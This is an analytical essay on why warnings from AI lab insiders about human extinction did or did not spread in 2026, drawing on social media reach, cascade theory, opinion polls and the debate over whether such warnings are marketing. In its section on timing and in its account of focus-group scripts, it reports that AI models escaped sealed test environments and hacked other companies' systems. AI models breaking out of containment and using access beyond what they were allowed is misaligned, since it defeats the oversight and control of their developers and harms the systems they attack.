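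| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Still at Anthropic | AI "could kill all humans", at over 10% within a decade | 30 million in about a day |

Coxon's post had 28 times as many views as Leike's. Over the first 48 hours, it had about 150 times as many as Sharma's. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, also gave a warning in January 2025, calling the race towards AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Fortune, 2025). Geoffrey Hinton, far better known than any of them, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger.

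Leike's post reaches a similar conclusion to Coxon's in quite different words, although Lichtenberg describes the two as nearly identical. Coxon named who might die, what might kill them and by when, while Leike's best-known line is a complaint about a company's priorities. Sharma's letter, which The American Bazaar quotes, attributed the peril to "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. The letter ran to two pages with footnotes, according to Tech Brew (2026). Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked it for expressing deep concern about "something".

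Blunt wording probably helped, but Hubinger's history shows that it is not enough. In a 2022 talk, he predicted that an AI that believed it could kill us would do so. Hardly anyone noticed, according to Reporter.gr's *AI*, which draws on a Washington Post article. He was then three years out of university and worked at a little-known nonprofit. In 2026 he led a team at a company worth about a trillion dollars.

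### Insiders, networks and algorithms

Coxon's insider status does not seem to explain how far his message spread, since Leike and Sharma were also insiders and held more senior jobs. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on building models until his last week, when he moved to safety research. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change.

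Coxon's case stood out because current AI lab employees backed him within hours. The computer scientist Cal Newport found their replies more shocking than the resignation, since former lab employees had made such claims before. Axios also thought the warning became vastly more explosive once Hubinger supported it. But support from current staff is not enough to cause a sensation. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg counts the letter among the earlier episodes that drew a weaker response. The September 2026 warning combined support from insiders with blunt wording, which the letter lacked. Hubinger had spoken bluntly in a 2022 talk, but he did not have the same standing then.

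A network of supporters explains why anybody saw a post from an account with almost no history. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspects that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plan in advance and asked them to amplify the post. Lambert considers this normal practice and calls the result "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Kokotajlo's episode of Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, also came out the same day. Coxon told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the post before publishing it. Althouse (2026) pointed out in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* that this statement does not rule out individuals, and Coxon did ask about ten people to promote the post.

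But Kokotajlo's 50,000 followers are only about 0.03% of 171 million. The early reposts may have started the spread, but other people had to keep passing the message on. Without knowing whether Leike and Sharma also asked friends to share their posts, we can't tell whether the network made the difference.

X's ranking system is even harder to judge, because outsiders cannot see what it did with the post. X's default feed, "For You", shows users what the ranking system selects. Users have to choose the chronological feed by hand, as thezvi (2026) explains in *Twitter Thoughts For You*. In July 2026 X changed the system to give more weight to "mutuals", people who follow each other. X reasoned that this would help clusters form around shared interests, Protos reports in *Crypto Twitter is back*. AI researchers are such a cluster, and many already use X as a sort of group chat.

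The timing of the change fits, but X reported only a small effect, a 1.19% gain in reach for small accounts. Coxon followed 22 accounts, so he could have had at most 22 mutuals. He may have gained more from the mutuals of people who reposted him, though that is a guess. Protos' *Nate Silver says X is rigged* reports that X's head of product has also confirmed that the system ranks paywalled articles lower. That gave Coxon an advantage over the Wall Street Journal article, because people could read his whole message without leaving X, but Leike and Sharma had the same advantage.

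### Timing

When Wired asked Coxon why his warning broke through when others had not, he said it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped from test environments. In the most prominent one, in July 2026, OpenAI models got out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lambert writes that OpenAI did not know about some of the hacks for weeks. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its own models the week Coxon resigned.

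These incidents fit the pattern well. When Leike and Sharma wrote, before July 2026, machines escaping their makers' control were still mostly found in films and thought experiments. Coxon's thread came later and mentioned a real example. The employees' open letter again fits less well, because it came straight after the attack and did not have the same effect. Lambert adds that AI had also become more impressive, with new results on famous mathematical problems. He compares the earlier warnings to striking matches on damp ground that had dried out by September.

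Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. Three pollsters and trackers found that American opinion on them moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. In Lichtenberg's account, Hinton had to persuade people on the merits in 2023, while Coxon addressed a public that already disliked the industry.

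This could explain why people were ready to think badly of AI companies. It is less clear why it would make them share a post about extinction, which has nothing to do with electricity bills. Sharma's letter also counts against the theory. It appeared in the month when opinion began to turn, yet it got less than a fifth of the views that Leike's post got in 2024, when hardly anybody was campaigning against data centres. Public hostility rose over several months alongside other AI trends, so two or three resignations are too few to separate its effect from that of the incidents.

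The incidents and the rapid support from current staff fit the evidence better than the other explanations. The wording probably mattered too. The post's 171 million views were unplanned, and nobody has shown that the same post would get as many again.

### Why a crowd is weak evidence

Lichtenberg also offers an explanation he calls less comfortable, the availability cascade, which Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999. In a cascade, a belief becomes more plausible because people keep hearing it. "Availability" refers to people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Kuran and Sunstein thought cascades keep going because people who know little about a subject treat other people's opinions as information, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Everyone who repeats the claim then adds to the pressure on the next person. Activists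 who understand this can try to start a cascade on purpose.

Social pressure can lead people to hide fears as well as doubts. Coxon complained that his senior colleagues toned down their public statements to sound sensible. If he was right, this pressure had made worry inside the labs look rarer than it was, and the replies on the night of 8 September came partly because it had weakened.

An information cascade is a related idea that needs no social pressure. Suppose that people in a queue must say, one after another, whether a claim is true. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three, and can hear the answers of everyone ahead but cannot see their clues. If the first two people say yes, the third should also say yes, even if her own clue points to no, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so no answer after the second adds information,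 and a thousand people saying yes are no stronger evidence than the first two. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person starts again.

Each person's clue is right two times out of three, so the chance that two clues are both right is 4 in 9, and the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 9. A cascade that gets going is therefore right four times out of five. That is better than one person's clue, but much worse than a vote among a thousand people who each judged for themselves.

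Lichtenberg points out that a true warning can spread through either kind of cascade just as well as a false one, so a cascade doesn't show that a claim is false. The relevant number in the model is how many people reached the conclusion on their own. Most of those who reposted Coxon had no private information about what goes on at Anthropic. Hubinger did, and he had been giving a similar warning since 2022, so he was not simply copying. Even the insiders are not fully independent of one another. Lambert accepts that a substantial group at the labs shares Coxon's view, but thinks that people there, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their judgement. If he is right, agreement among worried colleagues is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions.

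### Essays, videos and books

Detailed accounts have reached fewer people, but they are hard to compare with short messages because they take much longer to read or watch. One of the best known is AI 2027, a scenario of dozens of pages that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, a race between American and Chinese labs to build self-improving AI, and has two endings, one of which is human extinction. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, turned it into a video of about half an hour, which drew several million views on YouTube within months. That is a small fraction of the views Coxon got, but a lot for a half-hour video.

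Advocates use established video creators to reach more people. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI then worked with established creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", and told the paper that this had expanded its reach. Safety groups have also approached the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. Such videos can give a short message in the title and the argument in the video itself.

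Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached the New York Times bestseller list soon after it came out. Bestseller lists rank books without giving sales figures, and a hardcover can get onto one by selling several thousand copies in a week. Even a generous estimate of half a million copies sold would amount to only one copy for every 340 views of Coxon's post.

If each of the post's 171 million views lasted ten seconds, people spent about 475,000 hours on it, as long as 79,000 people would spend reading the 272-page book at six hours each. Both times are guesses, but they suggest that a book with a modest readership can take up as much of people's time as such a widely viewed post. The book's readers also get the premises, the objections and the authors' answers to them.

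Long texts can also spread widely on X. In February 2026, the month of Sharma's letter, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer posted an essay of several thousand words called *Something Big Is Happening*, which drew tens of millions of views in a few days. Shumer wrote it for friends and family who did not follow AI. He described how AI had taken over the technical part of his job and compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid-19 shutdowns. The essay was mainly about work rather than extinction.

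Shumer's essay is a weaker counterexample than its view count suggests. X shows only the beginning of a long text in the feed, so anyone who scrolled past the title and first lines, about as much text as a slogan, counted as a view. Only X could estimate how many people read the essay to the end. Its message also fits in one sentence (AI is coming for your job), and a reader who stopped early would still have got it, whereas readers who abandon AI 2027 on the second page miss the part where humanity dies out.

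View counts and sales figures don't measure whether people understood the message. A view might come from someone the post persuaded, someone who shared it to mock it, or someone who was looking for something else. Some people who buy a book never read it. Nobody knows how many people have followed all six steps of the case for existential risk and could repeat them.

### From the feed into the news

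News coverage of AI was becoming more focused on danger long before Coxon. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund analysed nearly 6,000 English-language articles from the year around the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. They found that in the six months after the launch, media attention to AI rose tenfold, and articles linked AI more closely with danger and centred increasingly on experts and political leaders. That focus suits short messages with famous signatures, such as the pause letter and the 22-word statement, which both appeared soon after the launch.

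Coxon's message changed in press coverage. Above its article, Kleine Zeitung ran a quotation that translates as "AI could wipe us out by the end of this decade". Coxon had written that the people building AI believe this. The body of the article quotes him correctly, but someone who read only the top would think he was making the prediction himself. The difference matters because his evidence was about his colleagues' beliefs. He had worked with them for three years, and they promptly confirmed much of it. He offered almost no evidence about the probability of extinction.

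Hubinger's estimate also changed in the retelling. The Free Press Journal reported that he put the risk above 10% "absent stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown between labs", but his post contains no such condition. Anyone reading his post beside Coxon's could also attach the 10% to Coxon's nearer deadline, a mistake like Shendruk's.

Hubinger later added that the risk from present models is low, as Anthropic's own risk report states, and that he is worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His estimate did not change, but the clarification might make readers less afraid of the chatbots they already use.

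## What the messages do to public opinion

A warning can affect people in four ways. It can teach them that serious people think AI could cause human extinction, raise their own estimate of how likely that is, convince them that the issue matters more than others they care about, or lead them to act, for example by signing a petition. Campaigners and critics often treat evidence of one effect as evidence of another. Campaigners cite polls in which most Americans sound worried as proof that the public wants action, and critics cite polls in which few people rank AI among the most important issues as proof that nobody believes the warnings.

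### Who has heard the warnings

Internet searches give a rough idea of awareness. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the 22-word statement came out, but were rare even then. The Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety that November, had little effect on them. People searched far more for "AI suicide", especially in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" had been near zero until that month. The paper describes search data as volatile and only illustrative. Searches also miss people who read about extinction in a newspaper and don't look it up.

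The public could also miss events that mattered a great deal to people in the field. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most participants in its August 2026 focus groups had not heard that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

People who know more about AI tend to worry more. In a survey of 1,110 US adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, from late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were. In a YouGov poll, 63% of people who used AI tools fairly often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. Neither comparison shows that information causes worry, because worried people may also read more, and experiments are a better way to test for a causal effect.

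### What a talk and three articles changed

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him and raised objections for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. The organisers gave attendees the same anonymous questionnaire before and after the event, and matched the responses of 89 people who completed both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, breaks down the change in respondents' estimates by how much they already knew.

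| Prior familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only six points. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in jumps. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times. The newcomers who changed their minds moved up by about 20 points on average, or one range. Two of the ten experts accounted for the whole fall in the bottom row.

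The study has no comparison group, and the speaker helped run it. Forty people answered only the first questionnaire, and any who left early because the talk failed to convince them would be missing from the results. People answered minutes after hearing the argument, so the study can't show how long the change lasted, and they were in a room full of others who had chosen to come. The event is still useful evidence that an hour of argument, with objections, can change the views of people who are new to it.

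In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found that it made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave another 100 Americans, paid participants recruited online, excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Three failed a reading test, leaving 97 in this "Doomsday" condition.

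After reading the articles, these people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The Bayes factor, which gives how many times better the data fit a real change than no change, was above 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes such articles will persuade people of existential risk, because the argument depends on loss of control. Readers may have come to think worse of AI without accepting that humans could lose control of it. The researchers compared people only with their own earlier answers, and the questions about control and safety testing were different before and after.

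Even a short text may have some effect. In a pilot by Wilson, described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal AI regulation. These figures are probably too high, because people asked straight after a warning whether it worried them tend to say yes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which existential-risk narratives also raised concern about catastrophe.

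All four studies gave people more than a slogan and measured their beliefs and attitudes, not what they did afterward.

### How many people expect extinction

Estimates of the share of Americans who fear that AI will end humanity range from 17% to 73%, and much of that range comes from how the questions are worded.

"Concerned" is the loosest word pollsters use. When YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults in April 2023 how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Two people who both put the chance at 1% could reasonably give different answers, one "very concerned" because the outcome is so bad and the other "not very" because it is so unlikely. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure, 73%. It asked about concern that future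 AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which even people who think humanity will probably survive can easily agree with.

Surveys that ask how likely AI is to wipe out humanity also give very different results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. About eight months later, 27% of the 3,008 registered voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults as a whole, but it is hard to believe that half the people who thought this likely changed their minds in eight months when other measures of concern about AI were flat or rising.

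People also seem to use "likely" loosely. In the YouGov poll that compared users and non-users, respondents rated nine possible causes of human extinction. AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity according to 44%, while 70% said the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. Humanity can be wiped out only once, yet at least 32% must have called both nuclear weapons and an act of God likely to do it.

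Public First, a London research firm, offered more answer options in a poll of 2,064 US adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would "almost certainly" destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds that 15% thought the risk very low, 7% saw none and 15% didn't know. A headline writer could truthfully report that 17% of Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, that 63% see at least a moderate risk, or that 78% see some risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% might tick either "moderate" or "very low".

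| Source | When | Answer counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouGov | April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| MarketingProfs | November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| SmarterArticles, citing Yahoo News and YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that AI will cause human extinction | 27% |
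| Blaze Media, citing Politico | September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Blaze Media, citing Politico | September 2026 | Almost certain, or a significant or moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Some changes of wording make little difference. After the 2023 pause letter, YouGov asked about a six-month pause with no introduction, with an argument in favour, and with arguments on both sides. Support was 58%, 61% and 60% respectively. The large differences come from asking a different question, such as one about concern instead of likelihood, or from offering different answer choices.

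Public First put the same question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, France and Germany. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk. Americans stood out more in the share who were almost certain of destruction, which was 17% against an average of 12%.

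### Before and after the warnings

Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids most of the wording problem. YouGov asked about the end of the human race before and after the 22-word statement came out. In April 2023, 46% were concerned, and in November, 43% of 1,989 adults were. The April round is not a clean baseline because it came 12 days after the pause letter, but concern did not rise over the more than seven months between rounds. The late-2024 survey in MarketingProfs used nearly the same wording and found a lower figure, 36%.

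Concern about AI had risen earlier in Britain. In 2016, when YouGov began asking Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a ten-point rise. The previous readings were from before ChatGPT, so the new technology may have contributed as much to the rise as any letter. The British and American figures are consistent if people's views shifted once, when they first encountered capable chatbots and read the first headlines, and then settled.

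The September 2026 warnings coincided with a bigger change, but only on one side of American politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Because the measurements are three years apart, the rise may have begun long before Coxon's thread. If the messages had simply frightened everyone who saw them, concern would have risen among conservatives too. Party politics may explain some of the difference, since President Trump had dismissed the danger while leading Democrats called for tighter control.

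Opinion about AI's effect on daily life shifted at a different time, before the September news about extinction. Quinnipiac University has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share saying more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, when Quinnipiac surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone. In late September, after three weeks of news about extinction, it was 53%, a change within the margin of error of just over three points. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose between the first two polls, from 56% to 70%.

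Other September polls suggest rising worry but don't separate extinction from other risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for The Economist from 18–21 September, reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. When Quinnipiac asked which of these two concerned people more, 52% chose harmful people and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of those who say they fear for human survival may therefore be thinking of something closer to a weapon than to the superintelligence Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

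### Believing it and ranking it

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and ranked AI that highly.

That 2% is about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Because of rounding, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 9%. So in this poll, believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether a voter treated it as a leading issue. This is more surprising than the headline, which says these voters "don't care". Someone who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a good deal about a third issue. The headline makes the same mistake as those that presented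 researchers' main worry as their only one.

Asking people whether extinction risk should be a priority also doesn't measure how they rank it against other issues. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had YouGov put the 22-word statement to 1,001 voters in July 2023, and 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. At the Harvard event, 93% agreed before the talk and 96% after it. Respondents can agree that something should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war without ranking it above any other issue. Choosing two issues means leaving out all the others, which is much closer to what a voter does at an election.

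Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. The poll gives this some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most contact with AI. Jain compares this to abortion before 2022, when polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that voters would put AI first only after a crisis.

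People who rank AI as a low priority may still support rules for it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the Politico poll, 48% backed a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. A politician would conclude from these polls that regulating AI is popular but that few people will base their vote on it.

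People who expect AI to destroy humanity also go on using it. In the Yahoo survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. This use is easy to reconcile with the belief, because the argument for extinction risk is about much more capable systems, and one person giving up a chatbot would do nothing to stop them. SmarterArticles instead treats the combination as a puzzle about what the belief does to the people who hold it.

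### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues ran the best-known test of extinction as a campaign theme. Their paper came from the Seismic Foundation (which works on public attitudes to AI), the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans through online panels and weighted the results to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

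The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four of the 18 messages, picked at random, and chose the most and least compelling, meaning the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent did this 15 times, and so saw each message three or four times. A message scores zero if people chose it as most and least compelling equally often.

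Jobs had the highest average score, followed by children, and all three messages about children did well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, with most of the support coming from Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk was last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and did best among 18- to 24-year-olds, where it was fourth of six. The researchers concluded that it "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

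That conclusion goes further than the method allows. Respondents could only rank messages against one another, so some theme had to come first and another last, whether all 18 would have led people to sign petitions or none would. The researchers had no control group and did not check whether anyone acted. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's score. The mental health theme scored below zero because of one line about AI as a therapist, and scored zero without it. The result does support a narrower claim, useful to a campaigner with one advertisement to buy, that in October 2025 a sentence about jobs or children appealed to more people than a sentence about extinction.

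Even that advantage may not carry over into politics, where the researchers were trying to measure it. According to the paper, the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, its strongest theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

They offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own experience. These findings are established in other fields, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms work this way for AI. The Harvard result is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to avoid the subject, because newcomers moved towards the frightening conclusion and none moved away, though they had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone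 Dies" in the title.

### Did the messages fail, or arrive too early?

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that extinction messages do not mobilise people and that campaigners should talk about something else. It points out that town halls about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in, while the largest AI safety protest looks small beside a single local dispute. The comparison is fair as far as turnout goes, but the difference may reflect the lack of a decision to influence as much as the weakness of the message. Opponents of a data centre can go to the meeting where their council could refuse it, and opponents of superintelligence have no such meeting to attend.

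The post also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the Seismic Foundation's survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Seismic, cite the same survey among polls in which concern was "holding steady" at around 60%. Unless the two claims refer to different questions, one of them is wrong, and neither should count as evidence of a trend.

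The other reading is that people had not yet heard the warning in a form they could believe. Engagious, a research firm, came to this view after running "dial tests", in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. It tested separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In late July 2026, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified and stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible scaremongering.

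The evidence is thin. Engagious does not report how many people took part or who paid for the work, and critics regard this kind of message testing as propaganda in any case. The researchers also changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding a passage admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the break-in may not account for the whole effect. The idea fits other evidence, though. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, changed opinion whereas AI warnings had not, and Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to viewers already knowing about Hiroshima. The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* similarly suggests that concrete stories about people raise concern more than abstract ones.

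The July focus groups may also help explain the uneven change in YouGov's figures. If warnings from AI insiders persuade liberals but not conservatives, a month of insiders saying that AI could kill everyone would raise concern only among liberals. That is a guess based on focus groups of unknown size, but it gives campaigners a reason to doubt that more famous signatures would persuade the half of the country they have not reached. Quinnipiac's finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies is another reason for doubt.

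The two readings mostly concern different effects, so they disagree less than they seem to. The case that the messages arrived too early is reasonably good for what people believe, because talks, articles and real incidents all seem to shift opinion. It is much weaker for how highly people rank the issue and whether they act on it. The Engagious participants supported the proposed rules in the first round, before the break-in had made catastrophe plausible to them, so their support did not come from believing in the danger. In The Argument's poll, many people who already expected extinction still put other issues first.

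The Argument asked its question three months before Coxon resigned and before the summer's break-ins. Asking it again would be a good test. If many more voters now think extinction is likely but AI is still at around 6%, disbelief in the warning was not the problem.

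## The claim that the warnings are marketing

Many people who disbelieve the warnings say that AI companies profit from them. In *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, the journalist Kat Tenbarge (2026) described a flood of messages after Coxon's posts, some from people who could not see what an industry gains by announcing that it may cause human extinction. She answered that apocalyptic talk is a "tried-and-true way to build market hype".

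### From criti-hype to the sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He was complaining about critics who believe a company's boasts and repeat them as warnings. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the word with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, in which Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that his company is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who takes this literally and warns the public about a "mind-control ray" makes the company look more valuable than it is.

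By 2023 critics were calling warnings about extinction marketing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said the pause letter was "dripping" with AI hype. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told The Guardian that the executives behind the 22-word statement were the people who could pause AI if they wanted to. Bender and Alex Hanna later wrote *The AI Con*, which treats the industry's optimists and its doomsayers as part of the same hype. KQED devoted a podcast episode to the book.

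Coxon's resignation brought the argument back within days. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the Canadian tech critic Paris Marx (2026) advised caution about the industry's "sensationalist warnings". The security researcher Nathan Hamiel (2026) revived his phrase "human extinction humble brag" in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else.

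The meaning of "criti-hype" has shifted. Vinsel used it to accuse outside critics of gullibility. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the campaign Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which accuses the companies themselves of a tactic. Vinsel's accusation requires showing only that a critic repeated an exaggeration, but Jones's also requires showing what the companies intended.

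### Four steps from danger to profit

Written out, the marketing argument goes like this:

1. A product that could end humanity must be extremely powerful.
2. Investors pay for powerful technology.
3. AI companies therefore gain when people believe the warning.
4. They issue the warning in order to make that gain.

Hamiel sums up most of this argument: "Powerful AI is profitable AI. Now investors give us more money!" Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, jokes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails.

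Step 1 is reasonable, since Carlsmith's argument also begins with very capable systems. But Carlsmith adds that developers may fail to make these systems pursue the intended goals, which would put off most buyers because they want software that follows instructions. Someone who hears only a slogan learns that AI is powerful but not why people might lose control of it, so the slogan makes a better advertisement than the full argument.

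Step 2 is weaker, because investors pay for expected profits, and a product that governments might ban is less likely to be profitable. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) imagined a salesman whose microwave cooks dinner perfectly, paralyses the family, and has a 2% to 25% chance of destroying the human race. He took the 2% from an old estimate by Altman and the 25% from Amodei.

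Warnings about jobs and hacking fit the marketing argument much better than warnings about extinction do. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a column from April 2026, noted that executives had largely shifted from extinction to these other risks. An employer may hear Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs as a promise of lower wage bills. When Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find flaws in major operating systems and was too dangerous to release widely, it was also telling every security department how good the model was. OpenAI similarly held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 as too dangerous. It later released the model, and according to the column the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI.

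Step 4 does not follow from the others. Dentists make money when people worry about their teeth, but most sincerely warn against sugar. The critics disagree about this step. Marx's title describes a deliberate scheme, and so does Tenbarge's subtitle, which refers to a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball thinks that tech companies have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sell, "intentional or not".

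The speakers may be lying, or they may be sincere but biased by their interests. They may also be sincere, and even right, while their warnings happen to help the companies.

### Are the speakers lying?

Dates and conduct are better evidence of whether the warnings are marketing than the speakers' statements about their own motives, which can't settle the question. Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but a marketer would write that too. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind said in an interview with the nonprofit Palisade Research that people should definitely distrust her because the lab pays her, as Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports. But the Straits Times column cites studies going back to the 1940s in which admitting an argument's weaknesses made it more persuasive. If both the denial and the admission count as advertising, nothing an employee says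 could show that the warning is sincere.

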